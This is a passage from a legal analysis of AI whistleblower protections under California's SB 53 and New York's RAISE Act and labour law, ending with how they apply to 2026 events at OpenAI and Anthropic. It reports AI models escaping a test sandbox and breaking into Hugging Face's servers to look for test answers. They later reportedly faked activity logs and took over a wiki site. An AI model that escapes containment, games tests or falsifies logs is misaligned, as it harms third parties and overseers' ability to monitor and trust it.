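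Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to "demonstrably prove" how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause for belief, which is much less than proof. But she has a sound point about the difficulty of predicting damage, since the law's threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

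LawAI argues that AI risks are too new and uncertain for anyone to calculate the resulting harm, so the threshold will discourage people from reporting. The wording implies that a risk of 49 deaths does not justify a protected warning to the government. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's general statute, which can cover significant harm to one person. An article in Tech Policy Press compares SB 53 with federal law, under which courts have not required a catastrophe before a government employee can report a "substantial and specific danger". SB 53 uses almost the same phrase but adds the catastrophic threshold.

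These critics sometimes overstate the threshold. LawAI's summary describes it as fifty deaths, but serious injuries also count, so an attack that put 60 people in intensive care and killed nobody would meet it. Tech Policy Press writes that SB 53 protects safety disclosures "only" above the threshold, but the law also protects reports that a company broke the transparency rules, regardless of casualties.

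The threshold also concerns the size of the harm more than its probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition does not require a catastrophe to be more likely than not. A researcher who sees a modest but real chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen can reasonably expect more than 50 casualties if it happens, so the threshold may exclude few serious warnings about biological weapons. It is more likely to exclude warnings about smaller harms, such as a cyberattack on a hospital that might kill a dozen patients. Courts will have to decide how small a chance can still be "material".

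SB 53 covers employees whose job may be to prevent an incident that injures one person, but it protects their warnings about a lawful danger only if the danger threatens more than 50 people. LawAI makes the related point that the law does not protect warnings about the risk of critical safety incidents as such. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, complained that weak security could let foreign spies steal a company's models. To be protected, an employee with the same complaint would need reason to believe that a theft could lead to one of the listed catastrophes, or that the company had broken the security commitments in its published framework. Showing that a theft was likely would not be enough. A broken commitment would usually be far easier to show than a possible catastrophe.

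SB 53 also leaves a gap by requiring that the harm come from a single incident. LawAI describes a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times. Each incident might cause 50 deaths or fewer, so an employee might be unable to report the risk under SB 53, however high the total. The law does not define "incident", and a court might treat a coordinated series of attacks as one. But deaths among unconnected users over several months would be very hard to count as a single incident.

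### Attacks that a person directs

SB 53 also covers harms only if they come about in certain ways. LawAI argues that the law does not cover the risk of a model committing a cyberattack, murder or theft at a human's direction, "no matter how large the scale". The relevant clause requires the model to act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That requirement does not apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it is enough for the model to give a human expert-level help.

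LawAI's reading of the clause may be too strict, because someone can direct an attack without supervising it. If a criminal gave a model a target and left it to work alone for a week, a court could well find that he had not meaningfully supervised the attack. If he approved every step, the clause would exclude the attack. To know whether the law protected a warning about future misuse, an employee would have to guess how closely the criminal would supervise the model.

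SB 53 might not protect the warning in the example that Bullock and Arnold used to argue for a danger standard. Their evaluators fear that users will manipulate a model into cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars. That is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, and a user sets each attack in motion. The law might protect their warning only if they expected more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and little supervision by the attacker. But the company also misrepresents its test results in public. If those tests formed part of its safety framework, the company would probably have violated SB 53, and the evaluators would be safer reporting the false statement than the danger.

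The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that lawful federal activity can still be deadly, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. San Francisco Public Press points to the Defense Department's partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, announced in July 2025, and concludes that employees have no protection if a federal agency accidentally kills people with an out-of-control system. That conclusion goes further than the text, because a court would have to decide whether such an accident was "lawful activity" and whether the company's carelessness in developing the model was a separate risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so employees on military projects can be even less certain of protection than their colleagues.

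### Warnings to the public

SB 53 does not protect covered employees who "warn the public", although Luskin describes it as doing so. LawAI criticises this omission because it applies even in extreme cases of imminent danger. The text supports the objection, since the list of permitted recipients is closed and a court could not plausibly add a newspaper to it.

The main defence is that a public warning can make a danger worse. The Legislature exempted employees' reports from public records requests because publishing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to handle. If a security engineer found a flaw that would let an outsider copy a model's weights, and published the details before the company fixed it, she might enable the theft she was trying to prevent. A confidential report gives the company and the state time to act. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*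 also accepts that legislators have to weigh whistleblowing against legitimate trade secrets, but argues that SB 53 does not go far enough.

This defence works well for technical details, but it does not justify letting a company punish an employee who calls it reckless without revealing secrets. It also depends on officials acting on what they receive. LawAI doubts that they can act when no law has been broken. The Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

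Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues, but the result is still discouraging for a law that depends on employees trusting officials.

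Ganz and Koch hope the state will relieve employees of some of this burden. They write that the Office of Emergency Services can specify the details of the assessments that companies must provide. This seems optimistic, because SB 53 tells the office to create ways to submit incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but does not clearly let it dictate how companies assess their models.

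### Confidentiality outside the company

LawAI and Luskin object that SB 53 requires an anonymous channel inside large companies but does not require confidentiality for employees who go to the government. They overlook the rules for the Attorney General's hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. The Attorney General's annual summary also may not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality.

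Luskin also doubts whether "the Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the federal one. It means California's, because the hotline in the bill belongs to that office. The question matters little in practice anyway, because SB 53 also permits reports to federal authorities, including the US Attorney General.

The critics are still right that confidentiality is incomplete. The hotline's guarantee covers only the initial review. The Attorney General may later pass the report to other parts of government, and the risks the office must weigh first do not include exposing the employee's identity. The hotline rule also does not cover someone who writes directly to a federal agency. A firm policy in the Attorney General's office could reduce the risk, so how much this gap matters will depend partly on how the office handles reports.

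Employees have good reason to worry that whistleblowing will hurt their chances of being hired again. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested the dismissal of a colleague, said she had been "terrified" of never getting another job in technology, according to San Francisco Public Press. A notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations states that an employer may not retaliate against an employee for whistleblowing in a previous job. That rule offers a whistleblower some help once a new company has hired her, but it would be hard to use against companies that quietly decline to interview her.

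### Penalties and damages

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own safety framework, making false statements, failing to provide required documents or failing to report incidents. The penalty does not cover retaliation. LawAI contrasts the $1 million cap with the $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5, which it argues is too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company at that threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes and $1 million in less than a day. San Francisco Public Press reports that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty for catastrophic incidents at $10 million.

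SB 53 may protect employees even less than LawAI suggests. A company that retaliates against a covered employee for warning of a danger that breaks no law might owe no civil penalty. The employee would sue under section 1107.1, which sets no penalty of its own, and FindLaw's text of section 1102.5 ties the $10,000 penalty there to violations "of this section".

LawAI acknowledges that damages could be a much stronger deterrent, because AI researchers often hold valuable equity. Daniel Kokotajlo valued his at about $1.7 million, and an employee who lost that much through retaliation could claim more than the $1 million cap. The employee would also have a personal reason to pursue the case, whereas the Attorney General has to choose among many possible lawsuits.

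A recent lawsuit shows an employee using the damages route, though it does not test SB 53, because the alleged retaliation came before the law took effect. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. In his complaint, he argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. Employees have to frame a danger this way when the law protects only reports of lawbreaking. Kim filed the suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when the publicity might have worried the company more than a $10,000 penalty.

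Luskin is less hopeful about lawsuits, because SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and sets no deadline for filing. It also permits arbitration agreements, which can move a dispute out of open court. She reasonably expects companies to exploit these gaps to make cases long and expensive. She also doubts whether employees keep their common-law claim for wrongful discharge, but the text largely settles that they do. SB 53's remedies add to those under "all other laws of this state", and the act does not limit existing rights.

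San Francisco Public Press correctly notes that SB 53 does not mention the equity clawbacks OpenAI had threatened. But it misreads a clause on the loss of equity value as preventing whistleblowers from suing over a fall in the share price. The clause only excludes such a fall from the property damage counted when measuring a catastrophe. If a company cancelled an employee's shares because of a protected report, a court would very probably treat that as retaliation.

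### The Right to Warn principles and the enacted law

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to adopt four principles, but the principles are still a useful measure of how much of what it asked for became law. SB 53 doesn't fully meet any of them, though it comes closest to the second.

| Principle in the letter | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested equity | Partly met | Contracts cannot block covered employees' protected reports, and companies cannot retaliate for those reports. A company can still forbid public criticism. |
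| A verifiably anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly met | Large developers must provide an anonymous channel and share reports with directors, and employees can call the state's hotline. SB 53 does not require proof of anonymity, include an independent organisation or mention former employees. |
| A culture of open criticism, with freedom to raise concerns publicly if trade secrets stay protected | Partly met | The law protects certain reports to managers and government, but none to the public or an independent organisation. |
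| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other processes fail | Not met | SB 53 does not protect public disclosure, even if officials ignore a warning or the danger is imminent. |

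## New York's removal of the provisions and the case that general labour law is enough

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a section on employee protections that covered contractors, outside evaluation firms and unpaid advisers, most of whom SB 53 leaves out. Legislators deleted the section in June 2025, before either house voted on the bill. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, argued that New York's ordinary labour law already provided most of the same protections. He was largely right about people who work in New York, but most employees of the leading AI companies work in California.

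### The section as introduced

Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025 with a memo listing four things AI companies needed to do. One was to "not fire employees that flag risks", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The original text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It prohibited them from retaliating against an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". The employee could tell the developer or the state attorney general, whether or not the developer was complying with the law. This danger standard was demanding, because "critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious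 injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill defined "employee" broadly, covering ordinary staff and corporate officers as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. A contractor could be a company or a person, so a firm that tested models for a developer would also have had protection. The bill also banned contractors from retaliating against their own staff, so an evaluation firm could not have dismissed an employee for warning the attorney general about a client's model.

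Developers and their contractors also could not "prevent" employees from making these reports. The section did not mention contracts, but a court could easily have read "prevent" to cover a confidentiality agreement.

The remedies were much weaker. An employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, but the section did not provide for damages or back pay. Only the attorney general could seek the civil penalty, which was at most $10,000 per employee for each violation and went to the employee. Developers had to post a notice of these rights but did not have to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The section also did not protect employees who reported violations of the RAISE Act itself, unless the violation created a risk of critical harm.

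### When legislators removed it

Published accounts disagree about when New York removed the employee protections. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), written just after the legislature passed the bill, reported that recent amendments had already removed them. But National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, listed them as part of the statute Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) stated that the March 2026 amending law removed them.

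The text of the bill shows that MultiState was right. New York reprints a bill each time legislators amend it and adds a letter to its number. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, the Senate bill had an "A" print on 3 June 2025 and a "B" print on 9 June, and both houses passed it on 12 June. The B print, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no employee section. Section 1422, which had contained the protections, covers penalties instead. Hochul signed this version, and the amending law of 2026 identifies the act it replaces as S. 6953-B. The employee protections had therefore been removed before she signed the bill.

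The law firms had probably read an out-of-date print. Jones Walker, Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) all described a duty to commission annual independent audits, although the B print had also dropped that duty. A reader commenting on *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi's close reading of the bill, had noticed that the download link on the state Senate's website led to an older version, so the mistake was easy to make.

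It is harder to tell which of the two June amendments removed the section. The forum post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* describes "detailed broad whistleblower protections" in the A print, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* lists such protections under the number A6453A. Either could be describing the March text under the wrong label. Jones Walker's summary is better evidence because it combines features missing from the March text, such as sending safety protocols to the state's homeland security division, with features missing from the B print, such as the audits. A print made between the two would probably have both. So legislators most likely removed the employee section on 9 June, three days before the vote.

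### The final law

Hochul's negotiations with the legislature could have restored whistleblower protections. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (December 2025) reported that she was looking to adopt California's law, which it noted protected whistleblowers. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it entirely. Bores negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept some of New York's provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

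The compromise left out California's employee protections. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March, repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with a new article that has no employee section. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists this omission as a notable difference between the two states' laws.

New York's lawmakers probably chose to leave out the employee provisions. The amending law opens with findings that closely follow California's, but it omits the finding that whistleblower protections help to make the industry transparent. A drafting accident is also possible, because SB 53's employee provisions are in California's Labor Code, apart from the transparency rules, and someone copying those rules into New York's business law could have overlooked them. Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, lists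 the changes she had agreed with the legislature and does not mention employees.

The final act lets any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and it exempts these reports from New York's public records law. The act also leaves rights under other laws intact, including those in section 740 of the Labor Law.

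### Bores's argument

Bores told MultiState that his office believed the New York Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the whistleblower section. He does not seem to have set out the argument at length, but the text of section 740 strongly supports it.

The argument that general labour law is enough would have failed a few years earlier. Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York's Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) called the old section 740 "extremely narrow". An employee had to prove that the employer had actually broken a law and that the violation created a substantial and specific danger to the public. An AI tester worried about a lawful release would have had no claim. Hochul also signed the amended version, in her first months as governor, and it took effect on 26 January 2022. It protects an employee who reasonably believes there is either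 a violation or a danger. Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021) reported that it also covers independent contractors and former employees.

### How section 740 works

Greater Rochester Chamber's *NYS Whistleblower Protection Act* reproduces the current text of the state's general whistleblower law. The law protects anyone who works or has worked for pay under an employer's direction and control. It also protects "natural persons employed as independent contractors" to further the employer's business, as long as they are not employers themselves. A freelance red-teamer is therefore covered, but a testing company or a consultant with her own staff is not.

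The employee must reasonably believe that an activity, policy or practice of the employer violates a law, rule or regulation, or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law does not set a minimum number of casualties or list the ways in which the harm must occur. Employees can be protected even if reporting problems is part of their job, which matters for people whose work is to find flaws in models.

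Section 740 protects an employee who reports to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress, state legislatures, courts, government agencies at every level, prosecutors and the police. This list is longer and clearer than SB 53's. Section 740 also protects people who testify in an official inquiry, and those who object to the dangerous practice or refuse to take part. It does not protect a report to a journalist.

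Section 740 has one requirement that SB 53 does not. Before going to a public body, an employee must make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. There are exceptions where:

- the danger to the public is imminent and serious;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
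- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone;
- the practice could endanger the welfare of a child.

The third exception would help many AI employees, because the managers who decide on a release have often seen the test results.

An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order the employer to stop retaliating, to reinstate the employee or pay future wages instead, and to make up lost pay and benefits. It can also award legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully, maliciously or wantonly. Retaliation includes harming a former employee's prospects with another employer, so the section gives some protection to people who fear an industry blacklist.

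For most AI workers in New York, the section that legislators deleted was weaker than the law they already had:

| | Deleted section of the RAISE Act | Section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and officers, plus contractors, firms and unpaid advisers working on critical harm | Current and former employees, and individual contractors who are not employers |
| What they can report | Risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in listed ways | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and any violation of law |
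| Recipients | The developer or the attorney general | A supervisor or any public body |
| Duty to tell the employer first | None | Yes, with exceptions, before going to a public body |
| Remedies | Temporary or preliminary injunction, and a penalty that only the attorney general can seek | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty and sometimes punitive damages |

Bores could add that the RAISE Act extends the reach of section 740, although the act doesn't mention that section. From January 2027, a large developer that ignores its own published safety framework will be breaking New York law, and any employee or individual contractor in the state will be able to report it under section 740.

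His "if not all" is an overstatement. The deleted section covered evaluation firms, their staff and unpaid advisers, and section 740 gives none of them much protection. It protects an evaluation firm's employee against her own employer, but only for reporting that employer's practices. It does not clearly protect her if she reports a danger at the developer. The deleted section also covered a risk of purely financial harm above $1 billion, which might not count as a danger to public health or safety.

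### A flaw that could kill 40 people

Suppose two people are testing a new model for the same large frontier developer in San Francisco. One is an employee on the safety team, and the other is a freelancer who sets her own hours and works for several clients. They find that the model gives expert-level help in releasing a toxic chemical in an enclosed space. They estimate that an attack could kill 40 people but would probably not seriously injure anyone else. The company has followed its safety framework and described the model honestly, so it has broken no law. Both testers tell their manager, who decides to release the model anyway, and both then write to California's Attorney General. The company dismisses the employee and ends the freelancer's contract.

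Neither the employee nor the freelancer has a claim under California's whistleblower statutes. The employee is almost certainly a "covered employee" under SB 53, and chemical weapons are among the dangers it lists, but a catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 people. Section 1102.5, the general statute, does not apply because she had no violation to report. She could argue that her dismissal violated public policy, but she would need to find that policy in an existing law. Neither statute covers the freelancer, who is an independent contractor.

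If the same two people work in New York and write to that state's attorney general, section 740 protects both. A reasonable court would call 40 deaths a substantial danger, and the danger is specific because the testers can describe what the model does and how an attacker would use it. The relevant "activity" is the company's decision to release the model with the flaw. The testers told their manager first and gave the company a chance to correct the problem. The freelancer qualifies because she is an individual who works to further the developer's business and employs no one.

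If the attack could kill 60 people instead, SB 53 would protect the San Francisco employee but still not the freelancer there. Nothing would change for the two New Yorkers. Even the deleted section of the RAISE Act would not have protected them, because its threshold was 100 people. Bores's argument is hard to fault on these facts.

The example favours section 740 in one respect, because the danger is concrete and the model is about to reach the public. If the testers feared only that the company's next model might deceive its developers, a court in either state could find the danger too speculative.

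### What a general statute leaves out

Section 740 mainly lets people sue after they suffer retaliation. It has no equivalent of SB 53's anonymous internal channel or reports to directors, which help warnings reach someone who can act on them. The deleted section had neither, so New York would have had to copy California's section to get them.

The duty to tell a supervisor first makes the lack of an anonymous channel more serious. Unless an exception applies, an employee who wants to approach the state quietly has to identify herself to the company first. To use an exception, she has to judge whether a danger is "imminent" or whether a manager would hide the evidence, and a court may later decide she was wrong.

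New York employers must post a notice about section 740, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Employers Prepare Whistleblower Protections* explains, but it is a general notice for every workplace. A machine learning engineer who reads it might not realise that a model's answers about chemistry could be a danger to public health. SB 53 requires a notice that explains rights specific to AI. People who don't know they are protected are less likely to speak up, although a company or union could easily fill this gap with a short memo.

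Unlike SB 53, Section 740 also does not mention contracts, which the deleted section might have covered. A New York court might well refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but an employee deciding whether to speak could not be certain of this. Shea, Tomezsko and Desruisseaux (2026), in *New York State Legislature Passes Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act*, describe a later, related bill that would limit agreements in which employees give up their rights under the Labor Law. It had passed both houses by May 2026 and was awaiting delivery to Hochul.

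A New York lawsuit may also be harder to win. Section 740 lets an employer defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds, and its text does not require the clear and convincing evidence that California does. A court can also order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact. New York courts do not generally recognise a claim for dismissal against public policy, so an employee who falls outside the statute has fewer other legal options.

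There is little evidence of how judges would apply the section to AI. Mondaq's *New York's Employers Are Caught in the Middle* calls the expanded whistleblower law "largely untested". A section written for AI would also have been untested, but it would have made clear that a model's capabilities can be a danger the law covers.

### Staff who work in California

The most serious weakness in Bores's argument is that section 740 may not protect people who work outside New York, and most major AI developers are in California, according to MultiState. The section does not expressly cover out-of-state workers, and New York courts presume that a statute applies only within the state unless the legislature clearly provided otherwise. An engineer dismissed in San Francisco could argue that her company sells the model in New York and that New Yorkers might die, but she would probably lose because the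 dismissal took place in California.

The rest of the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever its employees work. A developer in San Francisco will therefore have to follow its framework and report incidents to New York officials. Most of the people best able to tell those officials about a breach will be in California. Employees there may have some protection under section 1102.5, which covers reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" about violations of state law. The section does not expressly limit this to California's agencies or laws, but whether it covers a report to New York about New York's law is open to argument. A contractor in San Francisco could not argue that the section protects them.

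This does not show that legislators should have kept the deleted section. It applied to large developers without specifying where their employees worked, and the same presumption would probably have confined it to New York. In June 2025, when Bores gave his reason, SB 53 was still a bill, so nobody could be sure that Californian employees would get a danger standard. New York could not have been confident that its own law would give them one. It could have protected evaluation firms and unpaid advisers working in New York, but the final law does not.

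## How the protections apply to the events of 2026

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and four cases at OpenAI and Anthropic soon gave some idea of how far its employee protections reach. California law matters most here because both companies are based in the state and New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Two of the cases support the complaint that SB 53 protects warnings to too few recipients. The other two show why it helps that employees can report a company for ignoring its own safety plan.

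| Case | Who spoke | About what | To whom | Protection under California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings before the Hugging Face incident | Two OpenAI employees | Poor monitoring of models under test | Executives | Good if they reasonably suspected a breach of OpenAI's safety framework, uncertain otherwise |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | Three safety researchers | Disputed | Allegedly, an outside AI safety group | None for disclosures to a private organisation |
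| Resignation from Anthropic | Jacob Coxon | The risks of AI | The public | None for public statements |
| Release of GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | An alleged breach of SB 53 | The public | An employee could have safely reported the same suspicion to the state |

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena write in the LawAI commentary *When Reporting an AI Security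 Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the models seem to have done this without explicit human instruction.

OpenAI later published a technical report showing that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One was an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

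OpenAI let METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigate. But they could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. So OpenAI's employees were best able to tell the state what the company had known and when.

### Why the reporting rules reportedly did not apply

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold".

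Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, so Arnold and Llerena considered only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. They thought the models might have done this, but the public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought this would be the hardest part to establish, because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

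KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler but overly broad explanation, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to produce it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena therefore thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion.

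The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke at the hearing. Later in August, METR reported that the AI agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Snow's conclusion may still be right, because the question of catastrophic risk remains open, but it is now less secure.

Arnold and Llerena also point out a flaw in the rule's design. Officials often cannot tell whether an incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide. New York's RAISE Act defines critical safety incidents the same way, so its shorter reporting deadline would not have helped.

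### What an employee could have relied on

An employee's right to give a warning does not depend on whether the company has to report an incident. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example from a letter by House Democrats. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

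Constantin's account does not suggest that OpenAI punished either employee. If OpenAI had, their best argument would have been that they were reporting a violation of SB 53. If OpenAI's framework promised to monitor models during tests and the company failed to do so, any employee could have reported the failure to the executives or a government agency under section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute. If the framework made only a vague promise, such as appropriate oversight, the argument would have been much weaker.

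SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An employee who reasonably believed that OpenAI had withheld a required summary could also have reported that.

If the employees did not suspect a violation, they would have had to rely on SB 53's danger standard, which protects only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Those who tested or monitored models would probably have qualified. They would also have had reasonable grounds to fear two of the dangers the law lists: a model evading its developer's control and a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. LawAI's objection that the law may exclude attacks directed by a person would not have mattered here.

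The size of the harm would have been a bigger obstacle. An employee who warned only that a model might break into another company's servers would probably not have met SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, though evidence that the same model could shut down hospital systems might have been enough. The incident has made such a warning easier to defend, because a company can no longer easily call a model's escape from a test unforeseeable.

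SB 53's anonymous internal channel might have helped more than a lawsuit. If the two employees had used it to report a suspected breach of the framework, executives under pressure to release a model could not legally have kept the warning from the directors.

An employee who learned of the intrusion afterwards would also have had some protection. If OpenAI had not told the state within 15 days, the employee could have reported that failure as a suspected violation. Section 1102.5 protects employees who are reasonably mistaken, and the definition of a critical safety incident is unclear enough that a mistake about it could easily be reasonable. The employee might also have suspected a computer crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state doing the same thing deliberately would probably be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law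 against hacking. OpenAI does not seem to have intended the intrusion, which makes a violation harder to argue.

Hugging Face had the most urgent need to know, but none of these protections would have covered an employee who warned it directly, because it is a private company and neither statute lists it as a recipient. The same is true of other victims. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". OpenAI had reportedly known for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and had said nothing until independent researchers revealed it.

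### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

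Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had already spent heavily on such safeguards, and newer companies would find the cost harder to bear. Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with high revenue, so the effect on small companies would depend on whether legislators kept that limit.

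The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring and security, but they would also help whistleblowers. If the law required developers to monitor models under test, failing to do so would be a violation that any employee could report under section 1102.5. To be protected, the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives would no longer have to point to a promise in the company's framework or predict a catastrophe. Such an amendment could help them more than a lower casualty threshold would, because it would also protect staff outside the safety teams.

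### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". After they published a letter about their dismissal, the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also sent staff an internal memo (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI denies that it dismissed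 the three for raising safety concerns.

According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones during its investigation and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If staff shared such information without permission, the company would have an ordinary security reason to object. Disappearing messages would make it harder to find out what they had shared, although people also use them for innocent reasons.

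The researchers gave their own account in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond their job mandates. They deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also mention rumours about a shared memo to the board and say nobody at OpenAI raised the matter with them. According to the House Democrats' letter, the researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

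Their explanations differ. According to the letter, Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an unprecedented investigation, while the company was still developing them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. He discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

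According to the letter, Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Her case, as the letter describes it, did not involve an outside group.

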